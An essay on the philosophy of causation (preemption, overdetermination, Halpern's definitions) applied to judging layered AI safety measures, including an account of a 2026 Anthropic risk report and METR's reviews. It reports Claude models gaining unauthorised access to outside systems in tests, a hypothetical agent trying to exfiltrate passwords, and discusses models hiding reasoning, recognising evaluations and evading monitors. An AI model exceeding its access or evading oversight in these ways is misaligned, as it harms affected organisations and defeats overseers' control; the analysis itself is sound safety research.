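# Judging whether AI safety work made a difference when something else might have secured the same outcome

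## How a cause can leave the outcome unchanged

AI safety work includes any act meant to make artificial intelligence safer, such as research, a technical safeguard, a delay, a warning or a law. People judge such an act, called an *intervention*, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The difference between the two is the intervention's *counterfactual impact*. This impact can be zero even when the intervention worked as intended, because something else would have produced the same outcome. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly using examples of gunmen and thrown stones, and much of what they worked out also applies to safeguards.

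Suppose an AI agent working on a company's code tries to send a file of passwords to an outside address. A monitoring program detects the command and blocks it. Otherwise, the company's firewall, which lets nothing out to unknown addresses, would have stopped the file a moment later. The monitor kept the passwords safe, but it made no difference to whether they got out. Its intervention was the *actual cause* of the outcome, the event that brought it about in this particular case. The firewall was a *backup*, which did not produce the outcome but would have done so if the actual cause had been absent. The philosophical paper *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* takes its title from this distinction.

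Confusing the two questions can do damage. Suppose the company's accountant cuts every safeguard that made no difference. He removes the monitor because the firewall would have caught the file, and the firewall because the monitor did catch it. Nothing is then left to stop the passwords from leaking. The accountant tested each safeguard with the other still in place, but then removed both.

### Lewis's definition and the but-for test

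In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. He wrote as if this merely restated his other definition, in terms of regular succession, and never developed it. The modern theory begins with Lewis (1973), *Causation*. By then philosophers had a workable account of what makes a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, true. David Lewis's account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. "If the monitor had been off, the file would have got out" is true if some world where the monitor is off and the file gets out is closer to the actual world than any world where the monitor is off and the file stays in.

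On that basis, Lewis defined causal dependence between two distinct events, *c* and *e*, that both happened. Event *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. Lawyers use the same condition in the *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened but for it. The simple theory, as Hitchcock calls it in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, holds that causation is just causal dependence.

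Under this definition, we work out what would have happened without *c* by keeping the past as it was until just before *c*, removing *c*, and letting events run on. This excludes "backtracking", which is inferring from the absence of *c* that something earlier must have been different too. In the example, we leave the firewall in place and switch off the monitor. It would be backtracking to say that a company with no monitor would have been more careless, and so would have had no firewall either. People reason this way about AI developers quite often ("a lab that would skip this test would skip the others too"). This may be a sound guess about labs, but it doesn't establish what the test itself did.

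Safeguards seldom work with certainty, and Lewis later widened the definition to allow for chance, so that *e* depends on *c* if the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with a bomb wired to a Geiger counter and a dial that sets how many clicks will trigger it. Someone who turns the dial so that a few clicks are enough is a cause of the explosion that follows, even though the bomb might have gone off anyway. On this definition, counterfactual impact comes in degrees. If the firewall stops 95 of every 100 such transfers and the monitor stops them all, the monitor lowered the chance of a leak by only 5 percentage points, from 5 per cent to zero.

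### Two assassins, two stones, two shots

Lewis saw at once that an event can cause an outcome that does not depend on it. Suppose two assassins, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a dictator at a public event. Both take aim. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing A fire, holds back. If A had not fired, B would have, and the dictator would still have died. So A's shot fails the but-for test, even though it killed him. This is an example of *preemption*, in which one cause produces the outcome and so forestalls another that would have produced it. Philosophers call this version early preemption because B drops out before A's bullet kills the dictator.

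In late preemption, the backup cause keeps going until the outcome itself stops it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. Billy's, just as well aimed, flies through the place where the bottle had just stood. Billy's stone would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so by the but-for test she did not break it.

If both assassins fire at the same instant and each bullet is fatal by itself, neither shot forestalls the other. This is *overdetermination*, in which two causes operate and each would have been enough alone. The dictator would have died without A's shot, and also without B's, so the but-for test counts neither shot as a cause of his death. Some writers use the word more widely, for any outcome that would have happened anyway. Northcott's *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual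 theory of causation*, for instance, describes preemption as asymmetric overdetermination.

Lewis set the simultaneous shots aside because he thought people have no clear judgement about them, but he revised his theory to handle the assassins. On the revised definition, *c* causes *e* if a series of events leads from one to the other and each depends on the one before it, even if *e* does not depend directly on *c*. Between A's taking aim and the death, there is a bullet in mid-air. The bullet depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because B has already given up by the time it is in the air. If the bullet vanished at that moment, nobody would be about to shoot. (The ban on backtracking rules out the argument that with no bullet in the air, A would never have fired, and so B would have.) A's taking aim is therefore linked to the death by a chain of dependence, and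 no such chain starts from B.

Lewis's repair needs a moment when the backup can no longer produce the outcome and the outcome has not yet happened. Suzy and Billy's story has no such moment. When Suzy's stone is halfway to the bottle, its presence there depends on her throw, but the shattering does not depend on its presence, because Billy's stone is also on its way and would break the bottle if hers vanished. The same is true at every later point in its flight, so Lewis could find no intermediate event to link her throw to the shattering through a chain of dependence.

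Lewis tried several ways to explain how Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter when Billy's would have shattered it anyway, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them in detail. One is to say that a shattering a fraction of a second later would have been a different shattering, so the actual one did depend on Suzy's throw. Lewis rejected this because it counts too many things as causes. If a man eats dinner and then takes poison, the full stomach slows the poison and changes the time of death, so the dinner would count as a cause of his death. In 1986 he tentatively proposed comparing the original case with one in which Billy is absent and Suzy's throw is exactly the same. Without Billy, the shattering depends on her throw, and since the process from hand to bottle is identical in both cases, her throw counts as the cause in the original case too. This proposal has trouble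 with a case in which a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" together and the soldiers obey the major because he has the higher rank. The sergeant's shout reaches the soldiers just as it would if he had shouted alone, so it would also count as a cause.

Lewis's last theory, from 2000, based causation on whether, when and how one event varies with another. A slight change to Suzy's throw changes the shattering, while a slight change to Billy's does not. But the theory has the same problem as the dinner example, because it can count something as a cause of an event merely for affecting when the event happens. Jonathan Bennett's example is rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February. Hardly anyone would say that the rain caused the fire, though most would agree that it caused the delay. The example suggests that it is useful, when judging safety work, to specify whether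 the effect in question is the event or its timing, since some of this work can only postpone an outcome.

### Writing the story as equations

Most philosophers who work on the problem now use structural equations instead. An analyst lists the variables and writes an equation for each, showing how the others determine its value. Each equation represents a set of counterfactuals and works in only one direction, with the right-hand side determining the left. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, the analyst replaces its equation with the imagined value, leaves the other equations unchanged and works out the results.

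For the assassins, let $A = 1$ mean that A fires, $B = 1$ that B fires, and $D = 1$ that the dictator dies:

- $A = 1$
- $B = 1 - A$
- $D = A \text{ or } B$

In the actual case, $A = 1$, so $B = 0$ and $D = 1$. If we remove A's shot by setting $A = 0$, the equation for B gives $B = 1$, so $D$ is still 1. The dictator dies either way, so A's shot fails the but-for test. But B did not actually fire. If we hold $B$ at its actual value of 0 and again set $A = 0$, then $D$ is 0 or 0, which is 0, and the dictator lives. The death therefore depended on A's shot, given that B did not fire.

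The two calculations correspond to the two questions about the password file. We find the difference the intervention made by letting the backup respond as it would have without the intervention. To find what caused the outcome, we instead keep the backup idle, as it actually was.

If the model of Suzy and Billy records only who threw, and the bottle breaks when either did, the two children are interchangeable. So the model also needs to record whose stone hit. Suzy's stone hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit, and the bottle breaks if either stone hits. Billy's stone in fact missed. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. If we instead hold fixed that Suzy's stone hit and remove Billy's throw, the bottle still breaks. So Suzy's throw counts as a cause and Billy's does not, which is the correct result that Lewis's chains failed to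 give.

What may an analyst freeze, and at what values? Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, gave one answer in 2001 and another in 2005. Both versions let the analyst set other variables to values they never had, for instance by imagining that Billy did not throw, and both then needed further clauses to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the matter by allowing only actual values. Let $M$ be the model and $u$ the background circumstances. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ when three conditions hold:

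1. Both really happened: $(M,u) \models X = x$ and $(M,u) \models \varphi$.
2. There is some set of other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and some alternative value $x'$, such that $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\, \neg\varphi$. In words: change $X$ while holding $W$ as it actually was, and the outcome no longer happens.
3. $X$ contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

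If $W$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so everything that passes that test still counts as a cause. In the assassins example, the condition is met only if $W$ contains $B$.

When the shots are simultaneous, the result is odder, because the cause is the pair of shots and each shot is only what Halpern calls part of a cause. The equations are $A = 1$, $B = 1$ and $D = A \text{ or } B$. Without A's shot, $B$ is still 1, so $D = 1$. Holding $B$ at its actual value doesn't change this, since that value is 1. The same reasoning applies to B's shot. Without either shot, $D = 0$. Halpern counts this result as an advantage, because the older definitions did not distinguish two shots that were each enough from two that were both needed. If it had taken two bullets to kill the dictator, each shot would pass the but-for test on its own.

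This kind of verdict depends on which variables the analyst includes in the model. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire started by lightning and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough. In a model with three variables, for the lightning, the match and the fire, only the lightning and the match together count as the cause. The analyst could add a fourth variable for "the match alone started it", so that the fire breaks out if there was lightning or if the match alone started it. The fourth variable is 0, because lightning also struck. If the analyst holds it at 0 and removes the lightning, there is no fire, so lightning is now a cause by itself and the match is not part of one. Halpern defends this result because an analyst who adds the variable has decided to care whether lightning was involved. That is reasonable, but it means that two careful people can agree on every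 fact about a safeguard and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it was a cause, and a reader would have to compare their models to see why.

A case in the same paper closely resembles safety work. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin had poison ready but decided not to use it, and the intended victim drinks the coffee and survives. The equation has the same form as the one for the simultaneous shots: the victim lives if there is an antidote or if there is no poison, and both are true. So by the 2015 definition, the antidote is part of a cause of the survival, together with the assassin's decision. Most people would say the antidote did nothing. Halpern suggests ranking imagined situations by how normal they are and ignoring those that are less normal than what actually happened or not comparable with it. This would exclude the situation where the coffee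 contains poison and no antidote.

### The lawyers' test

Courts faced these problems long before philosophers formalized them. If two people each negligently start a fire, and either fire alone would have burned the house down, both escape liability under the but-for test. The alternative with the most support among legal scholars is the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. This means it belonged to a group of conditions that were all actually present, were together enough for the outcome, and would not have been enough without it. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985, building on the work of the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most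 scholars thought it improved on Hart and Honoré's version and that no critic had yet undermined its main idea. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, still argue for it over the but-for test, which they describe as dominant in philosophy, law and economics.

With the simultaneous shots, A's bullet and an unprotected dictator in its path were together enough for death, and without the bullet the rest of that set would not have been. A's shot is therefore a cause in its own right, and so is B's. With the two assassins, only A's shot belongs to a sufficient set, because B never fired. With the bottle, a set containing Billy's throw is sufficient only if the bottle is still standing when his stone arrives, and it was not.

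| Case | But-for test | Lewis's chains | Halpern's 2015 definition | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fires, B holds back | no cause | A's shot | A's shot | A's shot |
| Suzy's stone arrives before Billy's | no cause | no cause | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |
| A and B fire together | no cause | no cause | only the pair | each shot |

The result for the bottle assumes some knowledge of what happened. Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, a post to a discussion list for lawyers, gives the example of a man who swallows poison and dies of a gunshot before it can work. Under the NESS test, the poisoner did not cause the death, but applying the test, at least as Wright explains it, requires first deciding whether the poison was preempted or contributed. If that is right, the test organises a judgement about what happened more than it supplies one. The same is largely true of the equations,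 since someone has to write down that Billy's stone missed. The two approaches are also more similar than they look. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, expressed a version of the NESS test in structural equations and gave conditions under which it agrees with the older Halpern-Pearl definition.

Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, argues that whether someone's conduct contributed to a harm is a question of fact, while how far the law should hold that person responsible is a question of policy. He complains that American legal phrases such as "proximate cause" confuse the two. In one study he cites, almost a quarter of the people interviewed took "proximate cause" to mean an approximate cause, an estimated one, or something they had made up. The title of another of his papers, *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*,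 suggests a third question, which is whether the conduct left the victim any worse off than they would otherwise have been. The same three questions apply to a safety team. It may have contributed to a good outcome that would have happened anyway, and may still deserve credit for guarding against a danger it had every reason to expect.

### A disagreement that has lasted

After fifty years, there is still no agreed definition of an actual cause, and the proposed definitions differ even on simple cases. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a whole one. Jane is a cause of Bob's death under the older Halpern-Pearl definitions, but not under the NESS test or Halpern's 2015 definition, since Julie's dose was enough without hers. Yet if Julie's only alternative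 was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of a cause under the 2015 definition. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on options that Julie never took.

The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther instead delete facts from a model until it no longer determines whether the effect happens. They then restore the candidate cause and check that the effect follows, and still follows whichever of the other actual facts they restore. With the simultaneous shots, they can delete every fact and restore only A's shot, and the death follows. Each shot is therefore a cause by itself, as it is under the NESS test.

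Their main objection to freezing variables concerns switches. An engineer flips a switch so that an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives just as it would have without the flip. The flip does not seem to be a cause of the arrival. But suppose $F = 1$ if the engineer flips the switch, $L = 1 - F$ represents the train taking the left-hand track, and the train arrives if $F = 1$ or $L = 1$. If we hold $L$ at its actual value of 0 and remove the flip, the train never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. The assassin case has the same equations, so we can't use the equations alone to distinguish a reserve gunman from a second track.

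Andreas and Günther's method finds no cause of death in the three-line model, because $D$ equals 1 whatever A does. The method can identify A's shot as the cause if the model has another line for whether B came ready to shoot, so that B fires only if B is ready and A does not fire. A line like this is also worth including in models of real safeguards, because it records that the backup could have been missing, which people often dispute in practice.

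Newer work replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit only of men. Alice has bad credit and is refused a loan. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still refused. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have refused her as a woman, without checking it. By the but-for test, neither her sex nor her credit was a cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, her sex turns out to be the cause. Urbaniak and colleagues average over many choices of which facts to hold fixed, weighted by how reasonable each is, rather than searching for one choice that shows a dependence. This gives a degree of causal impact. (Dividing credit among several contributors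 is a separate problem, which arises with the warnings that preceded Britain's AI Safety Institute.) But their method needs a fitted probabilistic model of the whole process, which a bank may have but a historian of AI policy does not.

A minority thinks that the search for a better definition was a mistake from the start. A doctoral dissertation, *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), already called the debate premature, and Northcott has since given the plain theory its most developed defence. He starts from scientific practice. A controlled experiment changes one thing, holds everything else equal and records what changes with it, so it measures dependence. Anyone who wants to change an outcome also needs to know what it depends on. A definition that runs to several pages to match people's intuitions about the bottle example loses this link to experiment and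 intervention.

Northcott then tests whether people share these intuitions. He gave samples of about 40 people five stories of preemption and asked them to rate the claim that the preempting event was a cause, or a preventer, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). When one meteorite broke a window just ahead of another, people tended to agree that it was the cause, with an average rating of 2.24. In another story, a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new arrival although there is a stack of others on the desk. People tended to disagree that returning the coupon enabled the new guest to get a free drink, with an average of 5.59. Three more stories, about a baseball, a war and a football match, averaged 5.80, 5.02 and 4.62. Something else would have brought about the same outcome in every story, and in four of the five the average answer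 agreed with the but-for test that the preempting event made no difference.

Northcott concludes that the meteorite case is the exception and works like an optical illusion. He thinks people are used to seeing a rock hitting a window as enough to break it, and keep seeing it that way unless the story makes it obvious that the window was doomed. His choice of which answers to call the illusion is the weak point in this argument. He concedes in a footnote that his results fit the opposite reading equally well, and he rejects that reading because it would not cohere with a satisfactory theory of causation, but what counts as a satisfactory theory is part of the dispute. Other experiments suggest a more generous view of ordinary judgement. *A question of detail* (2021) proposes that when people ask for a cause, they have in mind the specific event as it happened, and reports that counterfactuals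 about that specific event do match the causes people pick.

For someone deciding what to fund or require next, Northcott seems right about what to measure, because money should go where the outcome depends on it. But actual causes should be recorded too, for a practical reason he doesn't discuss. The fact that the monitor caught the password file, rather than just running while the firewall caught it, is evidence that the monitor will catch the next one when the firewall is down. Northcott also found that people are much less willing to credit a cause that had a backup when it prevents something than when it brings something about. This difference moved answers by almost 2.5 points, more than any other feature he varied, and it matters for AI safety because that work is largely prevention.

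### Why safety work is hard to judge

In all these stories, the narrator tells us what the backup would have done, such as that B would have fired or that Billy's aim was perfect. Nobody can stipulate this about a real safeguard, and the usual ways of finding out are mostly unavailable.

Success in safety work usually means that something bad did not happen. An attack that never happens leaves very little evidence, and that evidence may look the same whether a safeguard stopped the attack, something else would have stopped it, or nobody was going to try. In the last case, the safeguard is like an antidote that a bodyguard puts in coffee nobody has poisoned. The person who drinks the coffee would find it hard to tell whether the antidote saved them.

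Many interventions also happen only once. Data on millions of smokers can establish that smoking causes lung cancer, yet it may still be unclear whether smoking caused one particular man's cancer. Similarly, the makers of a filter that screens a great many requests can measure how often it works, but a law passed in one year by one legislature is a single case. It also has no control group. An experimenter can learn what a drug does by withholding it from some patients, but nobody can observe an otherwise identical world where the law failed or the warning went unwritten. An assessor has to look for evidence about the backup instead, such as whether the firewall was switched on that day, or how far another team had got with the same result.

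## Why Anthropic's models were judged low-risk in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI models were doing much of the engineering work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and none had caused a catastrophe by sabotaging that work. There are at least three possible reasons. The models may be too weak to carry out serious sabotage, they may have no tendency to attempt it, or the company's safeguards may stop them. Each is a *layer*, meaning one of several safeguards or circumstances that could prevent the same harm. When all three are in place and nothing goes wrong, the outcome doesn't show which mattered, or whether the company could do without one.

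Anthropic assessed all three that August in its *Risk Report* (2026). The part on misalignment covers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation will use it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as a model altering the results of safety research or hiding a flaw in code for a future model to exploit. It excludes honest mistakes. A model's processing counts as *misaligned* only if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models.

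The assessment covers models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic kept for its own use.

### The argument as three layers

Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get round the oversight that Anthropic relies on. It does not claim that the models are weak overall. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of what they wrote, and at disguising their actions. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so.

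The next part of the case concerns the models' own behaviour. Anthropic accepts that they are misaligned in some known ways, but judges the expected harm from these to be low. It worries more about severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. If this affected a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, Anthropic would expect to have seen it by now. Earlier models with similar training showed no sign of it, and when researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, the results were easy to spot. Anthropic also thinks that training would seldom produce such misalignment without visible symptoms, and its assessments of the finished models found none. It concludes from these four arguments together that this kind of misalignment is "very unlikely", although it thinks each argument alone shows only that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic is less confident in ruling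 out severe misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, because tests can miss those circumstances.

The safeguards are the remaining layer. AI systems read records of the models' actions and pass suspicious cases to people. Other measures block actions outright. These include closed computing environments called sandboxes, reviews of new code, and security around the files that contain the models. Anthropic's main argument for this layer is that a model would need many attempts to do serious damage, that many of those attempts would happen where monitoring is running, and that catching one would be enough for staff to respond. If monitoring catches one attempt in ten, the chance that it catches at least one of 30 is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96 per cent. That holds only if the attempts are independent. If all 30 use the same unwatched route, the model is no more likely to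 be caught than if it had tried once.

To combine these judgements, Anthropic breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{it occurs}) \times \text{expected harm if it occurs} \times \text{fraction of the harm left unmitigated}$$

It then combines the results, using verbal grades instead of numbers. The known kinds of misalignment certainly occur, so the case for low risk there depends on low harm and good safeguards. For severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, the case depends almost entirely on low probability, since Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

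Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In four incidents that came to light that summer, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. The search missed a set of runs, and staff found the fourth only while gathering records for an outside evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

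In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz uses these incidents to argue against Anthropic's claim that it would notice serious misalignment in its models. Anthropic did not notice that its models were breaking into real websites until events at OpenAI, a rival developer, prompted it to look back. Mowshowitz expected stronger arguments than he found and would be inclined to rate the risk "medium". But he points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so the disagreement may be partly about words.

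### Two reviews that relied on the same layer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because the models' good behaviour was unproven and the monitoring was in doubt, only the models' limited capabilities could support a low rating.

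Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its own conclusions. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument, but not evidence that the company never collected or chose not to write down. METR was also not confident that such methods would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement therefore supports the rating less strongly than a separate investigation would.

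METR had seen more a year earlier, when Anthropic piloted this kind of assessment on a much weaker model, Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think these two points were enough alone, so they also examined each route to catastrophe separately. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the full report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sent the company written questions, and interviewed an employee to check the answers.

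One of METR's questions was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only the report could not have learned this.

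METR fully agreed with only one of the pilot report's three general claims, that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. It mostly agreed that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but objected that a model might not need to do anything complex to conceal a bad motive. It could have picked up a habit in training of leaving the motive out of its written reasoning. METR also mostly agreed that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, but thought Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule out *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model could learn to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere without mentioning this in its written reasoning. METR (2026) returned to this problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on a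 later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In 2025 these doubts did not change METR's conclusion, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was so limited. METR thought Opus 4 would probably still fall far short of what sabotage required, even if someone built expensive supporting software that let it do hour-long programming tasks reliably. Limited capability was a major reason for the conclusions in both years, but the claimed limits differed. The first of the 2026 report's eight main claims is only that the models are bad at acting in secret, and none is that they are unreliable at long tasks. The claim about secrecy is harder to establish, because a model that was good at acting in secret might not show it.

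### The catch and the wall

Suppose Anthropic's monitoring stops a model partway through sabotage that the model was too weak to finish. Did the monitoring prevent a catastrophe? Michael McDermott poses a simpler version of this question in *Redundant Causation* (1995). He imagines catching a cricket ball in front of a solid brick wall, with a window behind the wall. Did his catch prevent the ball from hitting the window?

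McDermott reports that nearly everyone first says his catch did not prevent the ball from hitting the window, because the ball would not have reached it anyway. He then points out that if the wall had been missing and he had not moved, the ball would have hit the window, so he and the wall must have prevented it between them. When he asks which of the two did, given that the ball never touched the wall, he says nearly everyone changes their mind and credits the catch.

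John Collins (2000), in *Preemptive Prevention*, replaces the wall with a reliable second fielder who would have caught the ball if the first had missed it. Now many people readily say that the first catch saved the window, yet it still had no counterfactual impact, so the but-for test gives the same answer in both cases. An analyst can also write the same equations for both, so Halpern's definition cannot distinguish them without the ranking of normal and abnormal situations that he adds to it.

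Collins's explanation is that some possibilities are too far-fetched to count. To see the catch as important, we have to imagine the backup failing. That is easy when the backup is a second fielder, because fielders often drop catches. But the world would have to be very different for a ball to pass through a brick wall, or for the wall not to be there. Another explanation is that the wall removes the threat altogether. A window behind a wall was never in danger, so the catch couldn't have saved it, whereas a window behind two fielders is in danger until one of them acts. These explanations have much in common, because we call something a threat only if we take seriously the possibility that it will do harm. Both also imply that the verdict should change if the wall is about to come down. If builders had been due to demolish it that morning and were running late, the catch would look much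 more like a rescue.

A weak model is like the wall if we know how weak it is and care only about that model on that day. If Opus 4 failed to carry out a month-long plot in 2025, luck was not the reason, and a monitor that interrupted such a plot would be like McDermott's fielder. But Anthropic can't inspect a model's limits the way a builder inspects bricks. It lists among the limitations of its argument that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

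Anthropic is also weakening the protection that limited capability provides, because its models are becoming more capable. One of its tests uses problems that its staff had already solved in their own work, leaving out those that an earlier model could reliably handle. Mythos 5 correctly diagnosed the cause of 50.3 per cent of them and Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thinks a score of 85 per cent would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. The test doesn't measure sabotage, but a model able to do a researcher's job is better placed to undermine that work. A historian could therefore conclude that limited capability would almost certainly have kept Anthropic safe in July 2026 even without monitoring, but a manager deciding whether to keep paying for monitoring has to consider that this protection will soon be gone.

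### What a redundant layer is worth

A manager in that position needs a number more than a verdict about causes. Suppose that a catastrophe can happen only if all three layers fail, that each fails with probability 0.1 over some period, and that the failures are independent. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The probability of catastrophe is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001.$$

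Without one of the layers it would be $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so removing a layer adds 0.009. In general, if the layers fail with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, removing the first adds

$$(1 - p_1)\,p_2\,p_3,$$

which is the probability that the first layer holds while both of the others fail. That is the only situation in which it makes a difference. In this example, each layer makes no difference to the outcome 99.1 per cent of the time. It may still be worth a lot. If the catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars, cutting its probability by 0.009 is worth nine billion dollars in expectation.

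If the models become capable enough that their limits no longer protect anyone, the probability of catastrophe rises to 0.01 with the other two layers in place, and to 0.1 with only one of them. Removing a layer then adds 0.09, ten times as much as before. The same monitoring software, with the same success rate, would therefore reduce the risk by ten times as much. So a developer can't work out how much its safeguards will reduce risk next year from how much they reduced it last year.

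The calculation also shows the mistake of the accountant who cut every safeguard that had made no difference. If he values each of the three layers at 0.009, he will expect cutting them all to add 0.027 to the risk. But the first cut adds 0.009, the second 0.09 and the third 0.9, which makes a catastrophe certain. Each valuation was correct only if the other two layers stayed in place.

### When the layers fail together

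The result of this sum depends mostly on the assumption of independence, and Anthropic's argument gives good reason to doubt it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. A model that could recognise when someone was watching and hide what it was doing could use that same skill to pass the assessments meant to find misaligned models and to evade the monitoring meant to catch them at work.

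Mowshowitz makes this objection to the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model turns out to be misaligned across a wide range of situations. Such misalignment must have escaped every attempt to detect it, so the safeguards that depend on detection have probably failed too. Anthropic partly allows for this by calling its safeguards "likely" to work against less hidden kinds of misalignment and only "somewhat likely" to work here. It is hard to say whether that reduction is large enough, because the ratings have no numbers attached.

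To see how much it could matter, suppose that each layer still fails with probability 0.1, but that whenever a badly misaligned model gets through the assessments, the safeguards fail half the time instead of a tenth of the time. The probability that both fail is then $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, where before it was 0.01. If limited capability still fails independently, with probability 0.1, the sums come out like this:

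| | Layers fail independently | Assessments and safeguards share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe with all three layers | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Added by losing the limit on capability | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Added by removing one of the other two layers | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Probability of catastrophe once capability no longer protects | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Added by then removing one of the other two layers | 0.09 | 0.05 |

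With a shared weakness, the catastrophe is five times as likely, and limited capability prevents nine times as much risk as either of the other layers, although all three have the same failure rate. This may partly explain why a reviewer would give most of the credit to limited capability without thinking that the safeguards were useless. It is also troubling, because developers are working to remove that layer. The model's skill at hiding is a capability too, so as models improve, limited capability stops protecting against catastrophe and the two remaining layers become more likely to fail together. The developer's risk could then rise from 0.001, at the top left of the table, to 0.05.

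Testing each layer separately would give no warning of this, because the safeguards tested alone would fail one time in ten in both columns. The difference appears only in tests of the safeguards against the models that had fooled the assessments. METR suggested a similar test in 2025, which was to try Anthropic's monitors on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. It was less impressed by what Anthropic had learned from such models so far. The misbehaviour in those trials was so broad and easy to trigger that auditors could be expected to find it, so their success was weak evidence that they would catch rarer or subtler kinds.

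Whether a model is too weak to carry out sabotage also depends on the safeguards it faces. METR complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be to sabotage safety research or to corrupt the data for training future models. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought the models of 2025 could conceivably manage such sabotage if there were none at all. A company that relaxes its safeguards because its models are weak may therefore make sabotage possible for those same models.

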